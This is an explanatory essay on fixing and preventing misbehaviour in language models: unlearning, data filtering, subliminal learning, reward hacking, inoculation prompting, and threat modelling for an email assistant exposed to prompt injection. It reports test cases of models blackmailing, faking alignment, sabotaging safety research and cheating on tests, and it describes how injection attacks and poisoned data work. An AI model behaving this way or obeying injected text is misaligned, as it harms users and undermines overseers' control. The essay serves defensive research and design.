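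Before developers can make a model unlearn something, they have to choose a forget set. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, studied requests to stop a model reciting particular songs and books. The lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" turned up in at least 147 documents in one training collection, and the same words also appear on the web in a Python file and a restaurant review. When the researchers built forget sets with an ordinary text search of pretraining data, unlearning reduced the passages that models could recite from the requested works by 21 percent on average, and from works that nobody had asked to suppress by 23 percent. Using the exact passages from the test as the forget set suppressed the requested works almost completely, but it also damaged the recall of other works and, in some models, general abilities. Flattery, unlike a song, has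 no set text to search for, so developers would first have to decide which training examples had taught the model to flatter.

### Training again

Retraining a model from scratch without the offending data guarantees that the data has no influence, but for a large language model this means repeating a run over trillions of tokens. As Xiao and Aranguri did with OLMo 2, developers who have kept a checkpoint can repeat only the later stages. They still need to know which data to leave out, and Xiao and Aranguri could identify only part of the data responsible. If no particular data caused the error, as when a base model invents birthdays, retraining will produce the same kind of error.

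A new training run also produces a different model, which may have new weaknesses, as D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers did. Developers who retrain must therefore repeat all their tests, including those the old model passed. Partly for this reason, companies often put a correction into the next model they already planned to train. Most of the changes that Kutasov and colleagues describe reached users this way, between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5.

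### Compared with a code patch

The repair to the greeting function changed a few lines and affects only the code that uses them, so it does nothing for an overrun in another program. Fine-tuning changes weights that contribute to every answer, and nobody can say beforehand how far the improvement will extend. It may be too narrow, as it was in Sonnet 4.5. Microsoft's first repair of the cursor code apparently missed a second path too, but a programmer could have found that path by reading the function. A learned repair may also extend well beyond its training examples. In one case, training on advice about other people's dilemmas stopped a model from blackmailing anyone.

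Code patches can also have side effects, and one proposed for curl would have introduced a vulnerability. A programmer can limit the risk by listing every place that calls the changed function and testing each one. Model developers have no such list, so they can only test a sample of the model's abilities and hope it includes the ones the repair affected. All ten of Chen and colleagues' models became worse at following instructions, but the loss was small enough to pass the researchers' check.

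Proof that the repair worked is the hardest of these to obtain for a trained model. An engineer can confirm the fix to the greeting function by reading it, but the evidence for a model is its rate of misconduct on a finite set of tests. No engineer can point to the weights that used to produce blackmail and show that they are gone.

A repair to a hosted model is easier to distribute than a patch for software on users' machines. The company replaces the weights on its own servers, and every user has the repaired model from the next request, as happened when OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of ChatGPT. Microsoft had to get its cursor update onto millions of separate machines, and any that missed it remained open to attack.

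After releasing a model's weights, a developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded, and someone who prefers the old behaviour has no reason to switch. Anyone who does switch can remove the repair by fine-tuning. If the repair used unlearning, they may also undo it accidentally by quantising the model to fit on a laptop.

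## Preventing misbehaviour before it is learned

Microsoft's ban on `strcpy` met three conditions: anyone could recognise the function by its name, a safer function did the same job, and a tool enforced the rule in every build. `memcpy` was harder to ban because its dangerous calls look just like its harmless ones. Model developers have no function names to search for, but they choose the training data and which behaviour to reward. Researchers have tried applying something like a ban to both.

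### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering the pretraining text comes closest to preventing misbehaviour before a model learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to train a model that knew too little biology to help anyone make a weapon. As a proxy for that knowledge, the team used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to such work. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects, and a simple program flagged every pretraining document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8 percent of the total. The stricter version of the filter discarded every flagged document. The milder version used a small classifier to review the documents flagged for roughly the last tenth of training, and restored almost half of them.

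The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the filtered text. The team had to choose its test questions carefully, because always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of WMDP-Bio right, while guessing among the four options gets 25 percent. On a version of the test that never showed the models the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge and common sense, they did about as well as a model trained on the unfiltered text.

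O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing biology. The models resisted relearning it over some 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as the best post-training safeguards had withstood. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations on chosen subjects. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid it, but taught the filtered models nothing about the missing biology.

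A model can still use a fact it never learned if someone supplies it. The filtered models answered well when the prompt contained the abstract of the relevant paper, so the filter offers little protection if the model can search the web. Circuit breaking helped against supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood supplied text and fine-tuning together. The team also acknowledges that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run many thousands. They expect an attacker's main obstacle to be getting good data, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

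This filter meets the three conditions fairly well. Biology has a distinctive vocabulary, a model can learn language and general knowledge just as well from other text, and a program can check every document. But the other text can't replace the missing knowledge for people who legitimately need it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could let its model consult a database for these people that other users cannot reach.

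### Conduct is harder to filter

O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which researchers filtered toxic and other harmful text out of the training data. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien's team conjectures that a model needs precise information, found only in a small set of documents, to describe a laboratory method, but needs no such information to be abusive or comply with a harmful request. It may even need examples of bad conduct in training to learn to avoid it.

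A filter that removes examples of misbehaviour from training data would also have to miss very few of them. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) built a task in which a model can pass the tests without getting the mathematics right. Models learned to cheat in this way when only 1 percent of their fine-tuning examples did so, and later reinforcement learning strengthened the habit and spread it to other tasks. If 10,000 of 100,000 solutions cheat and a filter removes nine in ten of those, the 1,000 it misses make up 1.1 percent of the remaining 91,000, which is still above the share that taught models to cheat in the study.

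Incomplete filtering may also make the problem harder to see. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of the model's answers to the usual test questions were misaligned. When the model was told to format its answers as Python strings, 25 percent were misaligned, and 22 percent were misaligned even when only a fifth of the data was insecure code. Another experiment used 6,000 recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. With a fifth of the recipes poisoned, the model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A developer who cleaned up most of a bad dataset and reran the standard test could easily conclude that the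 problem was gone.

### Data with nothing to find

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that contains nothing for a filter to catch. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A "teacher" model is told to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators. They fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on what remains. The student is then more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. Betley's number sequences, by contrast, contained suspicious numbers such as 666 and 911.

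Researchers still dispute the mechanism, but a toy model shows how it could work. Suppose a model answers number prompts with w₁ + w₂, and w₁ alone measures its liking for cats. Both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to like cats sets its w₁ to 1, so it answers number prompts with 1. The student also starts from 0 and learns to give the same answer. Both weights affect the answer equally, so training raises them equally until each reaches 0.5. The student now has half of the teacher's liking for cats, although it was trained only on numbers. If another 98 weights contributed to the answer, each of the hundred would end at 0.01, and the student would acquire almost none of the preference.

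Nief and colleagues found something similar in real models. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them, with the size set by a number called the rank. A preference for eagles passed strongly from teacher to student at rank 64, weakly at rank 8, and not at all when they fine-tuned every weight. The toy model doesn't explain why very small corrections also fail. The effect also depended on the system prompt. After fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, one student named the wolf in 50 percent of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, and in 13 percent with no system prompt. The original model did so 9 percent of the time.

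This makes subliminal learning look less threatening for a developer who fine-tunes all the weights. But Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT models trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works. Later studies found that more kinds of data can carry a preference. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transmission in all eight new tasks it tried, even after references to the trait had been removed with both fixed rules and a language model. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used faithful paraphrases of ordinary text as the data. Preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to them, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed chains of models, each trained on the previous one's output, and found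 that a trait faded only slowly once it had reached the first student.

If reading the data doesn't help, developers might look for the examples with the most influence on the behaviour. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) ranked number sequences by influence, using approximations to the influence formula. For one small model and a preference for dogs, removing the top-ranked sequences pushed the student's preference below that of the original model. The method worked much less well for elephants, and ranking whole sequences was close to useless on a different model. Masking individual numbers worked better, especially those on which teachers with different favourite animals would have disagreed, but an investigator needs the other teachers to find those numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* reports that its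 own method, STIFLE, can identify and prevent the transfer without harming the model's performance on the task.

A developer could restrict training data by its source. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking which model produced each piece of data and testing that model directly. With good records, a developer could easily enforce a ban on training with a misbehaving model's output, and could use a better-behaved model to produce replacement data. The ban would fail if nobody had noticed that the source model misbehaved.

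### Changing what earns the reward

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, so developers have no fixed set of examples to filter. They can change the tasks and the scoring instead. They most want to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task, for instance by ending a program before the tests have checked anything. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned such tricks on programming tasks went on to feign agreement with their training, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

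Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect in Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. They altered the tests for 103 programming problems so that only wrong answers would pass. The model's instructions hinted at two shortcuts, exiting early and writing the expected outputs directly into the code. Models that discovered the shortcuts were using them almost every time by the end of training. Jose and Stastny then averaged ten measures of misconduct. Eight came from the Petri audit, one tested whether the model would blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system, and one tested whether it would frame a colleague. Average misconduct rose as models learned to cheat, and did not rise in the runs that never learned to.

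When Jose and Stastny trained models on a version of the tasks with the shortcuts patched, the models learned neither to cheat nor to misbehave more widely. Patching a shortcut is comparable to banning a function, because the early exit is a recognisable line of code, a sound test does the same job as a faulty one, and the testing program enforces the change. But a patch covers only the loopholes somebody has found. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that capable models can reason about how developers evaluate them, so that reward hacking is no longer "a mere collection of localized implementation bugs". Some rewards also have no loophole in the ordinary sense, such as one that was meant to encourage a nerdy manner but also encouraged mentions of goblins.

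The other remedy, inoculation prompting, leaves the shortcut open and tells the model during training that it may use it. One version of the instruction states that passing the tests is the only goal and that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case". Jose and Stastny's models still learned to cheat under this instruction, but they misbehaved elsewhere about as little as models that had never cheated. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the technique the most reliable of the mitigations they tried. It probably works because a model that cheats with permission is not learning to break rules. Betley and colleagues gave the same explanation for why training on insecure code did far less damage when the user had asked for such code.

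*Conditional misalignment* reports that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its production models, but the evidence for the technique is mixed. In their own replication of Anthropic's study, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute saw no measurable benefit on the models they tested. As with the insecure code, a harmless prompt can also bring the misconduct back, and Dubiński and colleagues found that even an instruction with the opposite meaning to the inoculation could do so. Most of their tests used fixed examples from other sources. When the examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning, as they do in reinforcement learning, the remaining misconduct was usually smaller but did not disappear.

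### Adding good examples early

Developers can add good examples as well as remove bad ones. Kutasov and colleagues did so with stories about admirable AI characters, and Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a more controlled test. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on the same general text, varying only the material about AI. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two options, one of which would serve an AI with bad aims, for example by helping it avoid shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose that option before any post-training.

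| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus about 1% on AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus about 1% on AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A language model had written roughly 2,800 documents of each kind for every scenario in the first column, so a low score there may reflect little more than familiarity with those scenarios. The second column is a fairer test, and the good examples worked there too. They also helped much more than removing text about AI did, which fits O'Brien and colleagues' conjecture that models learn to avoid bad conduct partly by reading about it. Many of the documents show an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it.

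The advantage survived post-training. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model. Adding the documents only in the last 1 percent of base training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, so a developer need not start from scratch. However, the models were small, each condition had a single training run, and the post-training included no reinforcement learning of the kind that now dominates at the leading companies. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than acting well over a long task. Tice and colleagues report that their method failed to prevent emergent misalignment.

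Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* attempts to solve that harder problem by inoculating a model in advance, so that developers would not need to control the instructions in later training. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 on 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weak tests. Every check they made indicated that the model had adopted this view. Its answers praised reward hacking, kept to that position in debate, and approved of the model's own cheating. After reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their measure of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had never seen the documents.

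The same technique worked when the researchers used it to create a new link, between reward hacking and a preference for judging actions by their consequences. They suggest that documents can add an association but cannot easily break the one pretraining has already formed between cheating and wrongdoing. They tested one model on one set of tasks, with far less text than a company could use. A larger effort might succeed, though their warning about interviews with the model would still apply.

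Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found a similar gap between stated and actual motives. Their models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world, either by the rules of a charter or by the lowest price. The team first trained a model on 190 million tokens of text that included documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the price favoured the same crew. When the two favoured different crews, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. The team then repeated the fine-tuning after changing 164 of the examples (2 percent) to favour the cheaper crew over the charter's choice. This model followed the charter 13 percent of the time, though in conversation it still recited the rules and said it preferred them to profit.

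On charter clauses that the fine-tuning never demonstrated, the largest model complied 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model trained without documents about the charter. In another model, trained with reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning and without written reasoning, the charter documents had only an 8-point effect. Researchers at OpenAI likewise found that the effects of such documents tend to fade during reasoning training, whereas Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic saw them persist. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that the leading companies may have better training methods than the public ones they followed.

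### From the parts to the whole

The methods differ in what they cost and in what escapes them.

| Method | What it reduced in experiments | Cost | What got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out a subject | Knowledge of the subject | Under 1% of training computation; about 8% of documents | Facts supplied in the prompt |
| Closing loopholes in tasks | Cheating and the misconduct that followed it | Someone must find each loophole | Loopholes nobody found |
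| Inoculation prompting | Misconduct beyond the task | The model still learns to cheat | Misconduct under prompts like those in training |
| Adding documents about well-behaved AI | Bad choices in written scenarios | 2 to 4 points on tests of general ability | Emergent misalignment; motives taught by later examples |

Rust can give a stronger guarantee because its compiler checks an exact rule in each ordinary function, and functions that all obey the rule cannot cause an overrun together. Training data doesn't combine this way. Each list of numbers from the cat-loving teacher is harmless, as is each remark about out-of-tune recorder solos, but a model trained on enough of either can change in ways that appear in none of the examples. Good data gives no firmer assurance, since 164 examples outweighed a very large body of text about the charter.

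Even a perfect filter, one that caught everything a careful reader would object to, would let the number lists through. To match the compiler, developers would need a rule for data or rewards that let them prove how the trained model behaves on every input, and none of these methods provides one. Filtering out knowledge comes closest, because a model cannot state a fact that it was never trained on and cannot work out. Even then, the surrounding software has to control what the model can look up.

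## Threat modelling and system design around an unreliable model

No rule for training data can guarantee how a model will behave, so developers also have to limit the damage it can do when it misbehaves. Software companies use threat modelling to decide what limits a product needs. Microsoft's security team ranked it first among the practices in the company's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL).

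### A threat model for an email assistant

Suppose a company is designing an assistant that reads its user's email, opens their files and sends messages in their name. Assume for the moment that it is an ordinary program with no language model.

In the procedure that Lipner and Howard describe, the team first lists the assets, the things the software has to protect. These are the user's messages and files, and also the user's reputation, since people who receive a message from the assistant will think the user wrote it. The team then lists the entry points through which someone could reach the assets. Anybody can send the user an email with an attachment, and a thief can try to log in. For each asset, the team works out what could go wrong and how likely it is, and chooses countermeasures. A countermeasure can be a security feature such as encryption, or it can simply be software that works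 correctly. A short threat model for the assistant might look like this, with rough guesses for the likelihoods:

| Threat | Entry point | Likelihood | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief reads the user's messages | Login page | High with only a password | A second check, such as a code from the user's phone |
| An attachment takes control of the program | Incoming email | Low after fuzzing | Code that checks the size of every buffer |
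| Text in an email runs as a database command | Incoming email | Close to zero | Parameterised queries |
| The assistant sends a private file to a stranger | "Send" function | Low | Code that attaches only files the user has picked |
| The assistant deletes a message the user needs | "Delete" function | Low | Code that deletes only what the user has picked |

The last two rows rely on software that works correctly. A reviewer can read the code that attaches files and confirm that it has no other way of choosing one.

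Lipner and Howard say threat modelling ranks high because it directs the rest of the work. Programmers take most care over the code that blocks the worst threats, testers check that it does block them, and the team fuzzes the most exposed file formats first. For the assistant, that means testing the code that reads attachments before testing the settings menu. They point out that a threat model is useless if nobody acts on it. The ranking is the security team's shared opinion, and Lipner and Howard had no measurements to support it.

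### The missing countermeasure

A real assistant of this kind uses a language model that reads the user's request and the email. The model outputs requests for the surrounding software to run functions called tools, such as "send this message" or "open this file". Anyone who can email the user can therefore put text in front of the model, which makes prompt injection possible.

Prompt injection sounds like a relative of SQL injection, which programmers solved with parameterised queries. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, warned developers not to rely on this comparison. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, describes a recruiter's system that uses a model to score job applications. If an applicant hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it, the model may do so.

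A database fixes the structure of a parameterised query before it uses a value such as a customer's name, but a language model has no such stage. The software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside text, such as an email, into one sequence of tokens, and the model calculates the probabilities of the next token from all of it. Developers put markers between the parts, but the markers are tokens too, and the model can give them too little weight. Developers can also train a model to prefer the user's instructions, or run a detector over incoming text. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

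A further difficulty is that users often want a model to act on instructions it finds along the way, such as a tool's documentation. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares this to programs that load new code while they run. If the user of the email assistant says "reply with the information the sender is asking for", the sender's text has to influence what the assistant does. The parameterised query, by contrast, can always prevent a customer's name from changing a database command, because there is never a good reason for it to do so.

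According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, researchers at the security firm Salt Labs sent one email to an account connected to Manus, a commercial AI agent. Manus ran code from the email and warned the user only afterwards. The flaw now has a fix, but in a survey that TechRadar cites, 36 percent of consumers had given AI agents access to their email.

### The confusable deputy

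David C suggests that developers think of prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem. In the classic example, a compiler has permission to write to a company's billing file, and a user without that permission tells the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name. The compiler then overwrites the bills for the user. Programmers can fix this by making the compiler use the user's permissions, not its own, whenever it writes to a file the user named.

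The email assistant is in the compiler's position because it has the user's permissions and reads strangers' messages. But the fix works only if the software can trace each request to the person behind it. When the model requests a file, the software cannot trace that request to the user's words or the stranger's, because the model processed both together. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable".

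He therefore advises developers to assume that an attacker who can write to the model can use every tool it has, and to ask what the worst result would be. They should then limit the tools with deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that always makes the same decision on the same request. He quotes a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. For example, once an assistant has read a stranger's email, it can't open the user's files, because the stranger can't.

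That rule would stop most of the damage, but it would also stop the assistant from using information from a file to answer a customer's question. According to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, the rule's proponent admitted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

David C also recommends logging what the model reads and writes and which tools it calls. Attackers usually need several attempts to get an injection right, so a series of failed tool calls can reveal them early. He distrusts products whose sellers claim to stop prompt injection altogether, and filters that search for known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests it may be a poor use for a language model. He worries about a repeat of the 2000s, when companies built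 websites without protection against SQL injection and suffered a decade of breaches before safer habits became the norm.

### When nobody is attacking

Prompt injection needs an attacker, but a model can also cause harm without one. Rescorla lists three ways in which an AI agent can act against its user. The model or its provider may be malicious, an outsider may manipulate it, or it may go wrong because of an error or a vague instruction. Since developers cannot rule out any of these, he recommends treating the model as "maximally malicious" when designing the system around it. This is a planning assumption, not a claim about the model's intentions. The team then does not need to know why the model misbehaved, because a limit that prevents it from sending files to strangers works equally well against an injected instruction and a misunderstanding.

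Claude Opus 4 was handling email when it resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's tests, so the assumption seems reasonable even for an email assistant. More ordinary failures are probably much more common. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) examines one of them, in which agents pick a more powerful tool than the task requires. The remedies tested included instructing agents to retry a failed step with an equally limited tool before moving to a stronger one, and training them further to treat extra privileges as a last resort.

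The threat model for the assistant now needs a new row, and three of the old ones change:

| Threat | What the model changes | Countermeasure outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| A thief reads the user's messages | Nothing | As before |
| An attachment takes control of the program | Nothing in the code that opens it | As before |
| Text in an email acts as a command | The database is still safe, but the model may obey the text | Code that withholds tools after the model reads a stranger's message |
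| The assistant sends a private file to a stranger | An injection or a misread request can cause it | Only the user can name recipients and files, or must approve them |
| The assistant deletes a message the user needs | An injection or a misread request can cause it | Deleted messages stay recoverable |
| The assistant's summary misleads the user (new) | The model may make a mistake or repeat a sender's false claims | A link to the original message, which helps only if the user opens it |

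The new row is the hardest to deal with, because the assistant does harm without using any tool. Rescorla notes that restricting what a model can do offers no protection when its answer is the problem, as with a hidden request for a favourable review. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes messages that the security firm Barracuda found in October 2026. They contained a lure for the recipient and hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant, which might then present the message as urgent or legitimate. Barracuda did not say how widespread the messages were.

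### Designs that assume the model will fail

Some researchers share the NCSC's view of the models but are more hopeful about what careful design can achieve. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on today's language models. They propose giving up some generality by designing the system so that, once a model has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any action with harmful consequences.

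The strictest of their six patterns uses the model only to choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. A more flexible one makes the model write a program for the task before it reads anything from outside. Suppose the user asks the email assistant to send Ben a summary of what Anna wrote today. The model would write something like this:

```
mail    = read_mail(sender="Anna", date=today)
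summary = reader_model("Summarise these messages", mail)
send_mail(to="Ben", body=summary)
```

Ordinary software then runs the program. The reader model, which does see Anna's messages, has no tools and can only return text. If one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger, no files are sent, because the program has no line that opens a file and the recipient is already set to Ben. A parameterised query separates instructions from data in a similar way.

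CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on this pattern. It also tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against rules before any tool runs. One rule allows a payment only if the recipient's details came from the user alone and the recipient is allowed to see everything in the payment order.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the pattern. Anna's message cannot change who receives the summary, but it can change its content, so Ben might read that he should approve a payment. Asking the user to confirm each message would help if the user reads carefully, but that is difficult on a smartwatch or over a voice connection, and tired users approve things they shouldn't. The team also warns against skipping confirmation for messages within the same organisation, since an attacker may want to reach a colleague.

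### What the designs cost

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that an email assistant would lose little usefulness by planning in advance, because its sequence of steps should rarely depend on what a message says. Tests on more open-ended tasks gave much worse results. For *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 tasks in online shopping, software projects and daily life that could not be fully planned beforehand. For example, an agent might have to fetch a login code from an email halfway through. The table shows how some of the defences performed with GPT-4o. The last row instead shows a version of the open model Llama 3.3 trained to resist injection.

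| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| Repeating the user's request after each step | 63% | 31% |
| PIGuard, a filter that flags suspicious text | 10% | 2% |
| DRIFT, a plan that another model may revise | 30% | 1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Meta SecAlign, a specially trained model | 55% | 9% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, including GPT-4o. The test was extreme. Every task required the agent to change its plan and follow a helpful instruction from a third party, and the researchers told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation. AgentDojo, the older benchmark on which CaMeL had done well, has the opposite bias, with only 6 of its 97 tasks requiring a change of plan. How much CaMeL would limit a real email assistant depends on how many requests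 resemble "do whatever Anna needs" rather than "send Ben a summary".

In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL reduced successful attacks on a set of new test cases from 17.5 to 2.5 percent, but the agent completed only 27.5 percent of its tasks. With PromptArmor, which uses a model to remove suspicious instructions from the text, the agent completed 90 percent of its tasks, but 7.5 percent of attacks succeeded. All these figures are multiples of 2.5, so the test probably had only about 40 cases. *AgentSys* (2026) reports a slight gain in usefulness with a different design, but measured it on AgentDojo with a small, older model. Some of the extra work CaMeL requires is preparation. Its planning model has to know the format of each tool's output before it sees any, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes writing these descriptions as a modest, one-time job.

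The rules can also be wrong. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) examines the payment rule just described. A user who asks the assistant to pay a bill from a certain sender wants it to take the payee's details from the bill, which the rule forbids. Another user asks the assistant to pay Joe back for a bouquet, and the assistant looks up the price on a web page that an attacker has altered. The rule allows the inflated payment because it checks only the recipient, Joe. No fixed rule about payments is likely to suit both users, because the right decision depends on what each user meant.

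Xiang and colleagues conclude that a second model has to make some security decisions but should never see the untrusted text. For the email assistant, such a judge might see only the user's request and a proposed new step, such as "open the file budget.xlsx", and decide whether the request justifies the step. They concede that this gives no formal guarantee, and aim to make simple attacks fail and successful ones difficult. Christodorescu and colleagues are more sceptical of any protection that depends on a model. A check that refuses 99 percent of forbidden requests still lets 1 percent through. If the assistant reads every message that arrives, an attacker can keep trying, as in the animated-cursor attack.

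### Least privilege for an agent

Both camps rely on least privilege, the SDL's rule that software should have only the permissions it needs. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), researchers divide it into five levels for agents. Applied to the email assistant, they would work as follows:

- **Tools:** an assistant that only summarises has no "send" function.
- **Steps:** an assistant that can send messages may do so only when the current step calls for it.
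- **Details:** the software checks the recipient and the file name, as well as the choice of tool.
- **Data:** a search returns the matching messages and not the whole mailbox.
- **Delegation:** a second model that the assistant calls for help gets only the message it has to read.

Deciding which permissions an agent needs is harder than it is for ordinary software. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can choose its permissions once, and a reviewer can compare them with the code. An agent's purpose changes with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on item 745 in a project's list of issues. The agent needs access only to that page and its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same item, the agent needs different permissions, but its context now contains text from the page, which an attacker may have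 written. Clearing the context before working out the new permissions would be safe, but the agent would lose track of the conversation.

Developers can make an assistant's permissions too tight as well as too loose. *Authorization Architectures* recommends that tests measure wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users as well as prevented attacks. Users who keep meeting refusals may well grant the assistant full access to get their work done.

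### What to write in the likelihood column

For ordinary software, a threat model ranks threats partly by likelihood. The estimates are rough, but they rest on stable behaviour. The repaired greeting function, for example, handles a long name as well on the ten-thousandth attempt as on the first. An AI model's failure rate, however, depends on who is testing it and how often they try.

Exame's *O que é injeção de prompt* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic has since replaced. Injections against agents succeeded 4.7 percent of the time after one attempt and 63 percent after a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, the figure after a hundred would be:

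```
1 − (1 − 0.047)^100  ≈  0.99
```

The real figure is lower, so repeated attempts must work much less well in some situations than in others. A team that wrote 4.7 percent in the table would still badly underestimate an attacker who can send a hundred emails for almost nothing.

Estimates also change with the test. In *The Devil is in the Context*, no attack from a selection of existing test cases succeeded against a recent model, but 17.5 percent of the attacks in the new cases did. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested the PIGuard filter on DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter cut the success rate of a standard attack to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 89.5 to 54.4 percent. Attacks adapted to the filter succeeded 8.2 percent of the time. A team that had run only the standard test would have recorded the likelihood of a successful attack as zero and accepted a large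 drop in completed tasks for a filter that a determined attacker could get past.

The rest of the procedure still works. Assets and entry points are no harder to list when the assistant uses a model, and least privilege limits the harm either way. But the team has to replace every countermeasure that relies on the model working correctly with code outside the model. Where the team cannot reliably estimate how likely a failure is, it can follow Rescorla, assume that the failure will happen, and rank the threats by how much harm they would do. For the email assistant, sending a private file to a stranger then ranks first because nobody can undo it, and deleting a message that the user can recover ranks near the bottom. If the files belong to a lawyer's clients and the team can find no limit that both protects them and leaves the assistant useful, the NCSC advises not building it with a language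 model.

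## Red-teaming and what a clean result shows

After limiting what an unreliable model can do, a team still has to find out how the finished product behaves. Testers do this by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave. Software companies do something similar in penetration testing, which the SDL includes in the Final Security Review, a few months before a major release. But Lipner and Howard wrote that "penetration testing is not the way to achieve security". In their experience, threat modelling, code review, automated tools and fuzzing prevented or removed flaws much more thoroughly, and they thought a final review could not feasibly find every remaining flaw.

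They took a large number of findings as a sign that the earlier phases had failed. The team should then repeat the earlier work, not just fix the reported bugs and ship. If penetration testers get into the email assistant through six buffer overruns, the team should ask why the static analyser and the reviewers missed all six, improve the analyser or the engineers' education, and go through the code again, because there are probably more than six.

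### Going back when the earlier phase is training

Microsoft has had a red team for AI since 2018. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe its work, which by October 2024 had covered more than 100 products. For each attack the team records the weakness that made it possible. These are their five published case studies:

| What the testers did | Weakness they recorded |
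|---|---|
| Wrote forbidden requests inside an image, which the model obeyed more often than typed ones | Insufficient safety training |
| Connected a language model to speech software to run an automated scam | Insufficient safety training |
| Talked to a chatbot as a user in distress | Improper safety training |
| Asked an image generator for a secretary and a boss without giving their sex | Model bias |
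| Uploaded a malicious video file to a video-processing product | Server-side request forgery, number 918 in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses |

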